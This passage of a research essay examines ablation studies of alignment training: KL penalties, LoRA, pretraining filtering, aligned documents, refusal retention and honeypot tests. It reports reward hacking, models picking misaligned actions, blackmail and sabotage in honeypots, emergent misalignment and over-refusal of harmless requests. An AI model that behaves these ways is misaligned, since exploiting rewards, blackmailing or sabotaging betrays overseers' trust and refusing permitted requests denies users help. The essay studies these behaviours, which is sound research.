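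After SFT alone, the model won 37% of the comparisons. After 100 steps of PPO, it won 47.5% with the penalty and 48.2% without it, each averaged over three runs. Sun and colleagues suggested that LoRA itself limited the model's drift by leaving most weights unchanged.

LoRA limited drift less than the penalty did. By step 180, the unpenalized model had drifted about six times as far as one with the standard penalty, yet it still won 47–49% of comparisons. Across all runs, win rates peaked at moderate drift and then fell, so the result depends partly on when training stopped. The judges may also have missed some drawbacks of removing the penalty. When asked for short biographies, the unpenalized model wrote 218 tokens on average, compared with 171 for the penalized one, and a slightly smaller share of its claims was accurate (38.4% against 39.4%).

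When Sun and colleagues used a different measure of drift, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, as the penalty, the win rate was 49.8%. This result makes it harder to conclude that no penalty could help once LoRA was in use. The standard penalty may have had benefits that its drawbacks cancelled out.

To test their explanation, they needed to train all the weights without a penalty. They called this comparison critical but did not have enough processors to run it.

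Rottman and colleagues later made a similar comparison using group relative policy optimization (GRPO) on school mathematics problems. GRPO samples several answers to each question and rewards each according to how it compares with the group average. A program could check the answers to these problems, so the training didn't need a reward model.

They first derived a limit on drift for a network with a single layer. Ignoring small higher-order terms, it is

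KL ≤ μ · exp(μ), with μ = √(r · k) · (‖B₀‖ · ‖ΔA‖ + ‖A₀‖ · ‖ΔB‖)

Here r is the rank and k is the size of the input. A₀ and B₀ are the starting values of the two added matrices, ΔA and ΔB are their changes during training, and the double bars denote the most a matrix can stretch a vector. The proof first bounds how much the added matrices can change the network's output scores, which bounds the change in the log-probabilities and, in turn, the KL divergence. If nothing else changed, raising the rank from 4 to 128 would multiply μ by about 5.7.

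This is only an upper limit, so it does not prove that a high-rank model will drift or that a low-rank one will stay close enough to be safe. It also applies to yes-or-no outputs and plain gradient descent, neither of which matches how developers train language models. Rottman and colleagues offer it as intuition for their experiments.

The experiments used three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters (Gemma, Llama and Qwen), each trained for 300 steps at six ranks from 4 to 128, with and without the KL penalty. Drift grew with rank in all three. Removing the penalty changed average accuracy by at most 0.2 points on a set of harder mathematics problems. On the test questions most like the training data, average accuracy changed by less than 0.3 points for Llama and Qwen and rose by 1.5 for Gemma. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, it changed by between −0.7 and +2.2 points. The GPQA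 results were noisy. At individual ranks, the gap ranged from 9.1 points in favour of the penalty to 5.6 points against it, and there was only one run per setting.

The most informative experiment used Gemma alone and removed LoRA as well. The average rewards near the end of training were approximately:

| Weights trained | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 4 | 4 |
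| All weights | 3 | 0 |

Removing only the penalty from the full recipe barely lowers the score, and removing only LoRA lowers it by about one point. Removing both lowers it by four. The interaction is about −3, consistent with overlapping causes. An ablation limited to the top row would have made the penalty look useless.

Each cell has only one run, so the exact numbers mean little. The collapse may also depend on the learning rate. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) trained a larger Qwen model on mathematics at a fifth of that rate, and the model remained stable without a penalty. Smaller steps may therefore be a third ingredient that can prevent collapse.

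The collapse also differed from over-optimization, in which a model gets a high training reward by exploiting errors in that reward, because this model got zero reward. The experiment is good evidence that LoRA and the penalty can each keep training stable, but it does not show that LoRA can stop a model from exploiting a flawed reward model.

### Training on the model's own samples

SFT usually trains a model to imitate responses written by people or by another model, whereas reinforcement learning rewards or discourages responses that the model has just written itself.

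Suppose a model answers a question correctly in a formal style 20% of the time, correctly in a casual style 10% of the time, and otherwise incorrectly. Training only on the correct samples pushes the model towards two-thirds formal and one-third casual answers, all correct. The KL divergence from the original model is then log(1/0.3), or 1.2. If the model is instead trained only on correct casual answers, the divergence is log(1/0.1), or 2.3, although both models are always right. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) proved in *RL's Razor* that keeping all the correct samples gives the distribution closest to the original among those that are always correct.

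They then trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either SFT or GRPO without a KL penalty. SFT improved the new skill but weakened older ones, while GRPO left the older ones nearly unchanged.

GRPO also differs from SFT by pushing the model away from wrong answers. To separate the two differences, Shenfeld and colleagues tested all four combinations on the science questions, using the model's own samples or outside ones, with or without wrong answers to avoid. Models trained on their own samples drifted less and forgot less in both cases, and avoiding wrong answers made little difference. Testing every combination let the team measure each factor's effect with and without the other.

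The amount of drift explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification task and 71% in the language models. The small task also showed that a model can stay close to the original without training on its own samples. SFT on the correct labels closest to the original model's predictions made the network forget even less than reinforcement learning did.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested removing the KL penalty in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained four Llama and Qwen models with GRPO on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic puzzles, setting the penalty's coefficient β to either 0.05 or zero. The trade-off between learning and forgetting was similar with and without the penalty, except when the Llama models were trained on instruction following.

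When Llama 3.1 8B learned general knowledge through SFT on a larger model's answers, its accuracy on other tasks fell by 38.5 points on average, whereas GRPO caused no loss. The other tasks included two safety tests, so the result bears on alignment, though an average over several tasks could hide a change in refusals. SFT on the model's own answers also caused severe forgetting when the answers were all written before training began, but collecting new ones at the start of each pass through the data prevented most of it.

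Chen and colleagues concluded that models forget so little during reinforcement learning because they train on their own samples, not because of the KL penalty. When they removed the penalty, training on own samples was still mostly enough to limit forgetting. But their SFT runs used neither own samples nor a penalty, so they did not test whether a penalty would limit forgetting when a model trains on outside data.

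*A Comedy of Estimators* comes close to that test. Large training runs often save time by generating samples with one copy of a model while training another, so the samples are out of date by the time training uses them. When the samples were very out of date, training was unstable without a penalty, but a correctly implemented penalty with a β of only 0.005 stabilized it. The study measured accuracy rather than forgetting, but its results suggest that the penalty matters more as the samples become less like the model's current output.

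### Useless, redundant or broken

When removing the KL penalty changes little, it helps to check whether the model succeeded without it or failed even with it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a Llama model using scores from another language model, with penalty weights from zero to 0.1. At every weight, a stronger judge found similar reward hacking, meaning the model had learned to earn high scores without giving good answers. Redundancy cannot explain this null result, because nothing in the recipe, including the penalty at these weights, prevented the failure.

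In the LoRA experiments, the models did well without the KL penalty, which fits either explanation. The runs that trained all the weights support the redundancy explanation, at least for the stability of training.

Other recipes depend on a KL penalty. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) used one in its training method. Without it, models exploited a flaw in the reward in 42–55% of cases. Even a weight of 0.01 cut this to 0.7% or less under every prompt except one labelled "Pro-hack", where the rate was 7.6%. Larger weights mainly reduced accuracy.

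A penalty can also be harmful. In one experiment with an imperfect answer-checker, *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found that raising β to 0.3 lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty held the model to its original mix of right answers and wrong answers that the checker accepted, when training without the penalty would have reached a better mix. A small average effect could therefore hide benefits in some settings and harms in others.

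Sometimes the KL penalty doesn't work because of how it is implemented. Developers cannot compute the KL divergence over every possible response, so they estimate it from samples. The simplest estimate is log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) for each sampled response. If a programmer adds this estimate directly to the training loss, its average gradient is zero, because probabilities sum to one and the gradients cancel when averaged over the model's own samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* found that Qwen models with a low weight on this term performed much like models with no penalty, while higher weights could add enough noise to make training unstable. Removing such a term would not show what a working KL penalty contributes. The penalty works as intended if the programmer subtracts the same estimate from the reward instead.

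### Training length, reward quality and task

Slowing the drift may be enough in a short run but not in a long one. Rottman and colleagues stopped after 300 steps, and Sun and colleagues reported most of their results after 100, so neither experiment shows that LoRA would be enough for a run ten times as long. But long runs do not always need a penalty. Lambert describes a run with about a million sampled answers and no penalty, in which the reward climbed steadily while the drift rose and then levelled off. That run used answers that a program could check.

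The type of reward probably matters more than the length. A program that checks a sum makes far fewer exploitable mistakes than a model of human taste. The GRPO experiments of Rottman, Shenfeld and Chen and their colleagues all used checkable rewards. Training on its own samples and using LoRA may keep a model close to its starting point, but a small change can still do harm if a faulty reward model rewards it. Gao and colleagues noted that a well-aimed change could greatly alter behaviour while adding little KL divergence.

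The evidence is more divided for learned rewards. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes the penalty as significantly reducing reward hacking with some loss of performance, whereas Gao and colleagues found no advantage over stopping early. Both can be true, because a penalty that only has the same effect as stopping early will still reduce reward hacking in a run that would otherwise go on too long.

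The task also affects which kind of drift causes trouble. For agents that use tools over many turns, Lambert reports that the main problem is now the gap between the copy of the model that generates the samples and the copy that learns from them. The recipes for GLM-5 and recent Kimi models drop the KL penalty towards a reference model, but they exclude training signals from tokens on which the two copies differ too much. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final version omits it. These results don't show that RLHF can do without the penalty, because RLHF differs in its reward, its task and its other limits on drift.

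## When pretraining data and later training overlap

The KL penalty and LoRA act during the same stage of training. Ingredients from different stages can overlap too, because fine-tuning may teach a model something it already learned in pretraining. Developers rarely test for this by removing both ingredients, since changing the pretraining text requires another pretraining run. Tice and colleagues did those runs. They made two changes to the pretraining text, separately and together, and published the misalignment rate for every combination.

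### Filtering and aligned documents

The study asked whether models behave badly partly because they have read so much about AIs that behave badly. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters. It read 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens in midtraining, a last phase of pretraining that uses higher-quality text. The two changes were:

- Filtering removed text about AI. A keyword list caught fictional villains such as HAL 9000, company names, technical terms, and any document that mentioned a robot or an AI alongside a word like "kills". It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text, which the team replaced with repeats of other documents. The list was deliberately broad, so it also removed neutral and favourable writing about AI.
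- Aligned documents made up about 1% of the text. Other language models wrote them as news articles, lecture transcripts, film plots and so on. In each, an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well, often after considering the misaligned option.

The team wrote these documents around 2,671 of its 4,174 test scenarios. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they are the fairer test. On these held-out questions, the base models chose the misaligned action at the following rates:

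| | No aligned documents | Aligned documents |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 39.6% | 5.9% |
| Filtered text | 21.7% | 4.0% |

Filtering lowers the rate by 17.9 points when it is the only change, but by 1.9 points when the aligned documents are also present. A team that removed the filter from the full recipe would see only the smaller effect and might conclude that training on text about bad AIs does no harm, although the first column suggests otherwise.

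The formulas from the section on overlap give:

| | Add-one-in effect | Leave-one-out effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 17.9 | 1.9 | 9.9 |
| Aligned documents | 33.7 | 17.7 | 25.7 |
| Sum | 51.6 | 19.6 | 35.6 |

Two ingredients can be added in only two orders, so each Shapley value is the average of the other two numbers in its row. The two changes together lower the rate by 35.6 points. The leave-one-out effects add up to little more than half of that total, and the add-one-in effects add up to more than the total, as expected when causes overlap.

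The interaction of −16.0 points reduces both effects by the same amount. Filtering alone had an effect of only 17.9 points, so it loses nearly all of it, while the documents lose less than half of theirs. An ablation table will therefore always make the weaker of two overlapping ingredients look more dispensable.

Tice and colleagues concluded that filtering wasn't worth its complexity once a developer had added the documents. That is a sensible reason to drop filtering, but it doesn't show that filtering and the documents do the same thing.

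### The same rates in log-odds

With the aligned documents, the misalignment rate is already down to 5.9%, so filtering could not have lowered it by another 17.9 points. Some of the apparent overlap must come from this floor effect.

One way to allow for the floor is to use log-odds. If p is the misalignment rate, the log-odds are

log(p / (1 − p)).

A small change in the failure rate p moves the log-odds much more when p is near zero than when it is near 50%, because going from 6% to 4% removes a third of the remaining failures.

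On this scale, filtering has an effect of 0.86 by itself and 0.41 when combined with the documents. The effect roughly halves, whereas in percentage points it falls ninefold. If filtering had kept its full effect of 0.86, the model with both changes would have had a misalignment rate of 2.6%, and filtering would still have lowered the rate by only 3.3 points. The floor therefore explains most of the fall from 17.9 points to 1.9.

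Even the halving is uncertain. The published standard error for the model with both changes is about one percentage point, or about 0.26 in log-odds at a rate of 4%. The interaction in log-odds is −0.45, with a standard error of roughly 0.3 if the errors are independent, so the true interaction could be zero. In percentage points, the interaction is −16.0, which is much too large to be explained by standard errors of this size.

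The results differ for the questions that did have matching documents. On these questions, filtering lowers the misalignment rate from 44.7% to 30.9% without the documents and from 9.2% to 4.2% with them. Adding the documents therefore shrinks the effect of filtering from 13.8 to 5.0 percentage points, but increases it from 0.59 to 0.84 in log-odds. Filtering and the documents look redundant in percentage points but slightly complementary in log-odds.

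The effect of filtering also depended on when the team added the documents. When they were added only during midtraining, filtering lowered the held-out rate from 4.3% to 0.8%, a drop of 1.72 in log-odds and twice the effect of filtering without any documents. When they were added in a short extra phase at the end, the filtered model did slightly worse than the unfiltered one (1.5% against 0.6%). At such low rates, a difference of about nine answers per thousand looks like a large effect in log-odds.

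Percentage points suit a developer who wants to know how many misaligned choices a filter will prevent. Log-odds are more useful for asking whether two ingredients interfere or just have few failures left to remove. But the choice of scale is a convention, and agreement with one scale doesn't show how either ingredient works inside the model.

### What SFT and DPO did to the gaps

Every model then went through the same SFT and DPO. With the system prompt "You are an AI assistant", the held-out misalignment rates were:

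| Pretraining text | Base model | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 39.6% | 38.8% |
| Filtered | 21.7% | 25.7% |
| Aligned documents | 5.9% | 9.6% |
| Both changes | 4.0% | 8.8% |

The base models received a similar but not identically worded instruction in the question itself. Post-training barely lowered the unfiltered model's misalignment rate and raised the rates of the other three. Removing post-training from the model with both changes would appear to lower misalignment by 4.8 points.

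The most likely reason is the mismatch described earlier. The safety examples mostly concern misuse by people, not misconduct by the AI, so post-training had little chance to teach what the aligned documents taught. Safety examples about AI misconduct might have overlapped with the documents far more, which would have made the documents look less important. The team also did not train a model without the safety examples or report SFT and DPO separately in these results, so it is unclear which part of post-training raised the rates.

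The gaps between the models narrowed but did not disappear. Filtering alone now improved the model by 13.1 points, but by only 0.8 when added to the documents. The documents alone improved it by 29.2 points, and by 16.9 when added to filtering. The exact figures depend on the system prompt. When the prompt gave only instructions for answering, filtering alone improved the model by 4.6 points, but adding it to the documents made the model worse by 3.2.

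The system prompt is also an ingredient, and its effect is an unusually clear example of a floor. Changing "You are an AI assistant" to "You are a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant" lowered the unfiltered model's rate by 7.5 points, from 38.8% to 31.3%, but lowered the rate of the model with aligned documents by only 2.5 points, from 9.6% to 7.1%. In percentage points, the documents seem to make the prompt mostly redundant. In log-odds, both drops are 0.33, so the prompt is just as effective with the documents as without them.

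Tice and colleagues also tested a third kind of pretraining text, documents about AIs that choose the misaligned action. On the held-out questions, the base model trained on them did about as well as the ordinary one (40.1% against 39.6%). After identical SFT and DPO, it did much better (19.1% against 38.8%). An ablation that tested only the base models would therefore have missed the effect of these documents.

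Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many examples of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. But the benefit appeared only when pretraining included documents about misaligned AIs throughout. When the team added them late, the post-trained models were slightly worse than the ordinary model, at 41.3% and 42.6%. The model that benefited had also become less misaligned early in midtraining, while it was still training on documents about misaligned AIs, and the team could not explain why.

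### One training run for each recipe

Chance variation in a single training run could produce a result like that. The team trained each pretraining recipe once, at a cost of about $35,000, so the standard errors reflect only how the answers varied with the wording and order of the options. A second run with a new random seed might shift any of these rates by a few points. That would leave most of the 33.7-point effect of the aligned documents intact, but it could easily erase or reverse the 1.9-point effect of filtering.

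The test is also narrow. A model that picks the better of two written options may not act that way when it has tools and a long task. And the aligned documents described AIs facing the same sort of dilemma as the test questions. When the team tried fiction about kind and loyal AIs instead, it worked much less well.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. OpenAI trained one copy on 340 million tokens of aligned documents, another on the same amount of misaligned documents, and a third on neither. It then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code, but gave them no safety training. On the two-option questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller than in the original study.

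More realistic tests did not reproduce that order. In conversation tests, the copy trained on aligned documents had no consistent advantage over the one trained on misaligned documents. Both scored at least as well as the third copy, and substantially better on two tests. In tests where the model acted as an agent, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

The misaligned copy is a valuable control. Without it, OpenAI might have credited the gains in conversation to the good behaviour the documents described. But documents about bad behaviour produced similar gains, so the cause may be that both sets made the topic of alignment more prominent to the model. An ablation that only removes the documents can't separate the effect of their topic from the effect of the behaviour they describe.

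### When fine-tuning leaves a gap

Later training can make an earlier ingredient look useless in some training recipes and essential in others. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) studied two stages that were meant to work together. The first trains a model on documents that discuss its specification, a statement of how it should behave. The second fine-tunes it on examples of that behaviour. They compared models trained with neither stage, each stage alone, and both.

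When the amount of fine-tuning was small, training on the documents and fine-tuning complemented each other. When it was large, fine-tuning alone on examples that included reasoning scored almost as well as the combination on one of the models. But by then scores were so high that the test left little room for a difference. Enough fine-tuning may replace the documents, or the documents may still contribute something that only a harder test would detect.

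Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) varied both the content and the amount of fine-tuning in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. In their invented world, a model assigns trading runs to ships' crews. It can follow a charter, which ranks qualified crews by rules such as who has had the fewest runs this year, or choose the cheapest crew. Before fine-tuning, some models were trained on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and control models were trained on unrelated text.

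The main experiments used GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, and 190 million tokens of midtraining on the charter. What the documents contributed depended on the fine-tuning that followed:

- In ambiguous examples, the charter's choice was also the cheapest, so the examples did not reveal which motive to follow. Models that had read about the charter later followed it in 90% of cases where the two motives conflicted. Models that had read about profit-seeking dispatchers chose the cheapest crew in 92%.
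- In other examples, the charter's choice was not the cheapest, and the examples covered five of its seven rules. The control model learned those five rules as well as the model that had read about the charter, so the documents added nothing.
- For the two rules that the examples left out, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53%. In Gemma 27B, a smaller model, they raised it only from 26% to 37%.

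The second and third cases use the same recipe and differ only in their test questions. A team that removed the documents and tested only the five demonstrated rules would conclude that the documents were redundant. Testing the other two rules would show a loss of 34 points, because fine-tuning replaced the documents only for the rules it demonstrated.

Baines and colleagues also changed 164 of the 8,192 ambiguous examples, or 2% of the fine-tuning data, to favour profit over the charter. Compliance with the charter fell from 90% to 13%. In most of the models they tested, the charter documents then gave little or no advantage over unrelated text. Removing the documents would again change almost nothing, but this time because fine-tuning had overridden them. Removing an early ingredient can therefore have no measurable effect either because a later stage teaches the same behaviour or because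 it teaches the opposite.

Models trained with and without the 164 examples knew the charter's rules equally well and endorsed them at similar rates, so ordinary conversation would not have revealed the change.

The documents' effect also depended on the fine-tuning method. In another Gemma model, they increased charter-following by 34 points after supervised training on ambiguous examples, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning on the same task without written reasoning. Most of these results come from one training run per condition in an artificial setting, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other models, though the largest contrasts appeared at several model sizes.

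### Equal refusals before DPO and unequal refusals after it

An early ingredient may also have an effect that appears only after later training begins. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) tested for this in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They made six copies of a partly trained one-billion-parameter model, OLMo-2-1B after 49 billion tokens, and trained each copy on a final 500 million tokens from a different source. All six then went through the same SFT, which included refusal examples, and the same DPO, which rewarded helpful answers and did not target safety.

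One copy's final text was ordinary web pages. Another's was safety text, made up of harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. The researchers also ran the recipe with no final text at all. Averaged over three sets of harmful requests, the refusal rates were:

| Final pretraining text | After SFT | After DPO | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6% | 49.8% | 37.8 |
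| Web pages | 89.5% | 57.3% | 32.2 |
| Safety text | 88.2% | 64.2% | 24.0 |

Tests run after SFT would show no increase in refusals from the safety text. At that stage, the model trained on it refused slightly less often than the model trained on web pages. But its refusal rate fell 8.2 points less during DPO, which left it 6.9 points higher. The advantage was largest on XSTest, a set of short unsafe prompts (16.2 points), and smallest on AdvBench, a set of blunt harmful instructions (3.3 points).

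The table also shows that any final text helped a little. Web pages alone reduced the loss by 5.6 points compared with no extra training. This was about two-fifths of the 13.8-point reduction with the safety text, so comparing the safety text only with no extra training would have overstated the effect of its content.

Lu and colleagues repeated the test with reinforcement learning in place of DPO. They rewarded the models for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a task unrelated to safety, and used a KL penalty. Both models learned the task about equally well, reaching 59.4% and 58.7% accuracy. Refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web-page model and by 6.1 points in the safety-text model. A second arithmetic task gave a similar result, with losses of 18.2 and 10.5 points.

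The two models learned the arithmetic equally well, so the safety-text model probably did not keep its refusals simply by learning less. In one DPO run, training also changed both models' weights by almost exactly the same amount. The reason the refusals survived is still unknown. The researchers checked a direction inside the network that earlier work had linked to refusal, but it did not cleanly separate the two models.

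### Order, content and dose

The safety text helped preserve refusal only when it came last. In a further experiment, two copies of the model were trained on the same safety text and web text in opposite orders. When the safety text came second, DPO lowered refusal by an average of 20.9 points. When it came first, DPO lowered refusal by 35.9 points, about as much as in a model never trained on the safety text. A list of the training datasets would therefore not distinguish the two copies.

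The content of the pretraining text mattered too, but the results were mixed. Mathematical text and a second kind of web text gave no protection. Text about how AI should behave had almost no overall effect, even though it contained more refusal phrases than the safety text, which counts against the idea that the model was just copying phrases. But synthetic educational text unrelated to safety gave partial protection, and after DPO, the refusal rate of the model trained on it was not significantly different from that of the model trained on safety text.

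The effect faded as the final text became a smaller share of all the text the model had read. The protection was 9.1 points when the safety text was 1% of the earlier training, 3.0 points at 0.1%, and about 0.5 at 0.0125%. The 3.0-point figure varied so much between seeds that it could be zero. The researchers also varied the share by shortening the final text while keeping the starting model fixed. The effect was again clear at about 0.1% and almost absent at 0.01%.

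An ablation on a small model can overstate the same dataset's effect on a large one. For a model already trained on 4 trillion tokens, keeping the share of safety text at 1% would take 40 billion tokens of it, 80 times as much as in the original experiment. Lu and colleagues' corpus had only 219 million distinct tokens.

The safety-text model refused more often but was not clearly less harmful. A separate classifier that rated the harmfulness of answers showed at most a weak difference between it and the web-page model. The safety-text model also refused more harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and it scored 0.9 points lower on a set of general ability tests. It may have kept a broad habit of refusing without getting much better at distinguishing which requests to refuse.

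In Pythia, another open model with a billion parameters, refusal fell by 25.3 points in the web-page version and by 10.5 in the safety-text version, without the extra refusals of harmless requests. But the two versions were less closely matched after SFT, so this is weaker evidence of a hidden difference. In both models, the repeated runs varied SFT and DPO but not the final stretch of pretraining.

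### Why a delayed effect does not prove redundancy

One plausible explanation is that the safety text and SFT both taught the model to refuse, so the safety text's effect showed only after DPO wore away what SFT had taught. If so, the safety text and the refusal examples in SFT are redundant causes.

But the safety text may only have made the refusals learned in SFT harder to erase, without teaching the model any refusals itself. In that case the two ingredients are complementary, because without the refusal examples there would be no refusals for the safety text to preserve.

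Both accounts predict that the two models will refuse equally often after SFT but not after DPO. Their predictions differ if the refusal examples are removed from SFT. If the safety text is a backup, the model trained on it should still refuse many harmful requests before DPO begins, and the web-page model should refuse few. If the safety text only protects existing refusals, neither model should refuse many. Lu and colleagues kept the refusal examples in every version, so their results are consistent with both accounts.

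This gap appeared after the models had gone through an additional stage of training, with no ingredient missing. It therefore doesn't show redundancy, which concerns what happens when another cause is missing. The gap is closer to the case of the yeast gene that matters only in salty surroundings than to that of a pair of paralogs.

### Learning the same material earlier

In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) found a delayed effect outside alignment. They pretrained small models on web text, trained them on text about music until they stopped improving, and then fine-tuned them on chemistry. For some models, they also included part of the music data in pretraining. This early exposure made almost no difference to how well the models predicted music text after the second stage, but models with more of it forgot less during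 the chemistry fine-tuning.

Those models had seen more music data in total, so the team also fixed the total and varied how much of it was used in pretraining. Saving all of it for the second stage gave the best results right after that stage. Moving some of it into pretraining made those results worse but improved retention. A developer who chose between the recipes before the chemistry stage would therefore pick the one whose model later forgets more.

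Feng and colleagues explain this with a simplified network of two linear layers. The network learns strong patterns first and never learns those below a threshold strength. If a pattern specific to music has strength β in music data, and music makes up a fraction α of the pretraining data, the pattern's strength in the pretraining data is αβ. A strong pattern can therefore exceed the threshold even when α is small.

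If pretraining contains no music, the network starts the second stage with no music-specific features, and in this model it can't develop them later. It can improve at music only by changing features it also uses for other text, and chemistry training overwrites those shared features. If pretraining does contain music, whatever the network stored in music-specific features survives, because chemistry training never activates them.

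If something similar happened with the safety text, that would support the backup account, because the early data gives the network a second place to store the same skill. But the theory does not easily explain the order experiment, in which 500 million tokens of web text were enough to undo the protection. It also describes a far simpler network, and the experiments measured prediction error rather than refusals.

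The timing of safety data within pretraining can also matter. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compares models that began training on rewritten harmful text and refusal examples at the start of pretraining, after 20% or 60% of it, or never. The benefits were clearest after the models were trained further on school mathematics. With ordinary text generation, the models that began the safety data at the start or after 20% were safest afterward. They had also trained on more safety data than the models that began later, so the experiment does not separate the effect of timing from that of quantity.

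Exposure to misaligned responses during pretraining can also make later training more dangerous. Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour sometimes makes it misbehave in unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In a synthetic test, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that the mix of pretraining data barely affected this spread on the easiest task, but that on the hardest task, more exposure raised it from about 7% to 15%.

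Tice and colleagues also trained their models further on 728 million tokens of programming examples and multiple-choice questions. Misalignment rates stayed close to their post-training levels, so the differences between the models persisted without growing. However, fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sporting advice caused emergent misalignment in every model, and the aligned documents gave no consistent protection.

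## What published ablations of alignment training do and do not show

Tice and colleagues trained a model for every combination of their two changes, which few studies of alignment training do. Readers can still learn a lot from the other studies by asking whether a remaining ingredient could have had the same effect as the one removed, and how bad the result could have been with both removed.

### Rewriting prompts and rewriting responses

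Kutasov and colleagues reduced blackmail and sabotage by Claude Sonnet 4 with a dataset they call "difficult advice". In each example, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. One user, who protects a power grid from hackers, asks how far automated defences should act without human approval. Claude produced the examples in six steps:

1. Divide Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave, into sections.
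2. Invent scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. Draft the user's prompt.
4. Rewrite the prompt to improve it.
5. Write a response, with a system prompt that encourages Claude to follow the constitution.
6. Reread the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite the response to fit it better.

The team tested the trained models on honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. Before this training, Claude Sonnet 4 took the misaligned action 22% of the time. Training on the full dataset lowered the rate to about 1%. Without the prompt rewrite, the rate was 2%, which was within the margin of error of the full dataset's result. Without the response rewrite, it was 19%. The team concluded that the response rewrite was the most important step and that it "accounts for a 19x reduction in misalignment rate".

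The response rewrite could have hidden a benefit of the prompt rewrite, since a careful answer may teach the same lesson even when the question is clumsy. The team did not report results for a dataset with neither rewrite, but the starting rate of 22% limits how much could be hidden. If training on such a dataset would leave the model no worse than before, then without the response rewrite, the prompt rewrite could lower the rate by at most three points, from 22% to 19%. In the full recipe it lowers the rate by about one point, so at most about two points are hidden. With the three safeguards, by contrast, removing each one showed only a hundredth of what it could do alone.

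The assumption could be wrong, because bad training data can make a model worse. But Claude wrote all the responses, and the dataset without the response rewrite did no harm on these tests, so it seems unlikely that the model would get much worse.

The prompt rewrite may also have an effect that honeypots don't measure. It was meant to remove unrealistic patterns, such as users introducing themselves by name or giving far more background than a real person would. More natural prompts might help the model apply what it learned to real users. The team had a broader automated assessment of behaviour but reported the results of these removals only as misalignment rates.

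The response rewrite and the system prompt in step 5 are more likely to overlap. The rewrite replaces the draft response, so it could make up for a draft written without the system prompt. Kutasov and colleagues did not report removing the system prompt. They expect that newer models could do both steps at once.

In another of the team's datasets, a similar system prompt was very effective without any later rewriting. Training Claude on its own good responses to scenarios like the honeypots lowered the misalignment rate from 22% to 15%. When Claude wrote those training responses with the best system prompt, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on the difficult-advice dataset without the response rewrite lowered the rate only to 19%, even though that dataset also used a system prompt. A team that had tested the system prompt in only one of these datasets could not have predicted how well it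 would work in the other.

Adding the response rewrite to the other five steps lowers the rate from 19% to about 1%, so the claim of a 19-fold reduction is correct as a comparison between two datasets. But the reduction can't be credited to the rewrite alone, because the rewrite needs a scenario, a prompt and a draft to work on. Without the scenarios there would be no dataset, and the rate would stay at 22%. By the same reasoning, inventing the scenarios would account for a 22-fold reduction.

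The ratio is also sensitive to small errors in the final rate. The reduction would be 9.5-fold if the true rate were 2% and 38-fold if it were 0.5%. In their introduction, Kutasov and colleagues describe the final rate as zero, which would make the ratio infinite. The drop stays close to 18 percentage points in all of these cases.

### Documents, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Kutasov and colleagues also studied how their methods combine. They trained base models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, then on ordinary chat data. With enough documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Adding stories reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone, so the documents did not make the stories redundant.

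The team then prepared four versions of a smaller model and gave each the same reinforcement learning for harmlessness. Beforehand, one version had received only generic fine-tuning. The other three had been trained on the constitutional documents and then, respectively, on generic fine-tuning data, high-quality harmlessness examples, and answers to questions about Claude's values.

No version had the harmlessness examples without the documents. The experiment therefore measures how much the documents add to generic fine-tuning and how much the harmlessness examples add to the documents, but not how much the documents add once a developer has good harmlessness examples. The developer would need to know this last quantity, the leave-one-out effect, before dropping the documents.

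The evidence about reinforcement learning is better, because Kutasov and colleagues tested every version throughout the run. They report that the versions that were more aligned at the start stayed ahead. If reinforcement learning had taught the same things as the documents, the version not trained on them should have caught up. It might still do so in a longer run or with different training tasks.

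The team writes that the documents' effect "interacts positively" with reinforcement learning. As defined earlier, a positive interaction requires the gap between the versions to widen. A constant gap means the two effects are additive.

The team also describes the improvements as stacking, which is compatible with a great deal of overlap. The three safeguards stack too, although the second one added contributes only a tenth of what it would alone.

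One small effect in the same research was clearly not caused by overlap. When the team ran a scaled-down version of its usual alignment training, misalignment on the honeypots fell only slightly before levelling off. Most of the misbehaviour remained, so no other ingredient can have been preventing it. Kutasov and colleagues attribute this to a gap in the training, which consisted almost entirely of chats, whereas the honeypots required the model to use tools. When they added tool definitions and more varied system prompts, scores on the honeypots improved faster, even though the model never needed the tools during training.

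### Removing the stages after SFT

Developers have compared models before and after reinforcement learning since InstructGPT. In 2022, OpenAI found that people preferred responses from a model trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then reinforcement learning to responses from a model trained with SFT alone. Because reinforcement learning always followed SFT, this comparison measured what it added to SFT but not what it could do alone.

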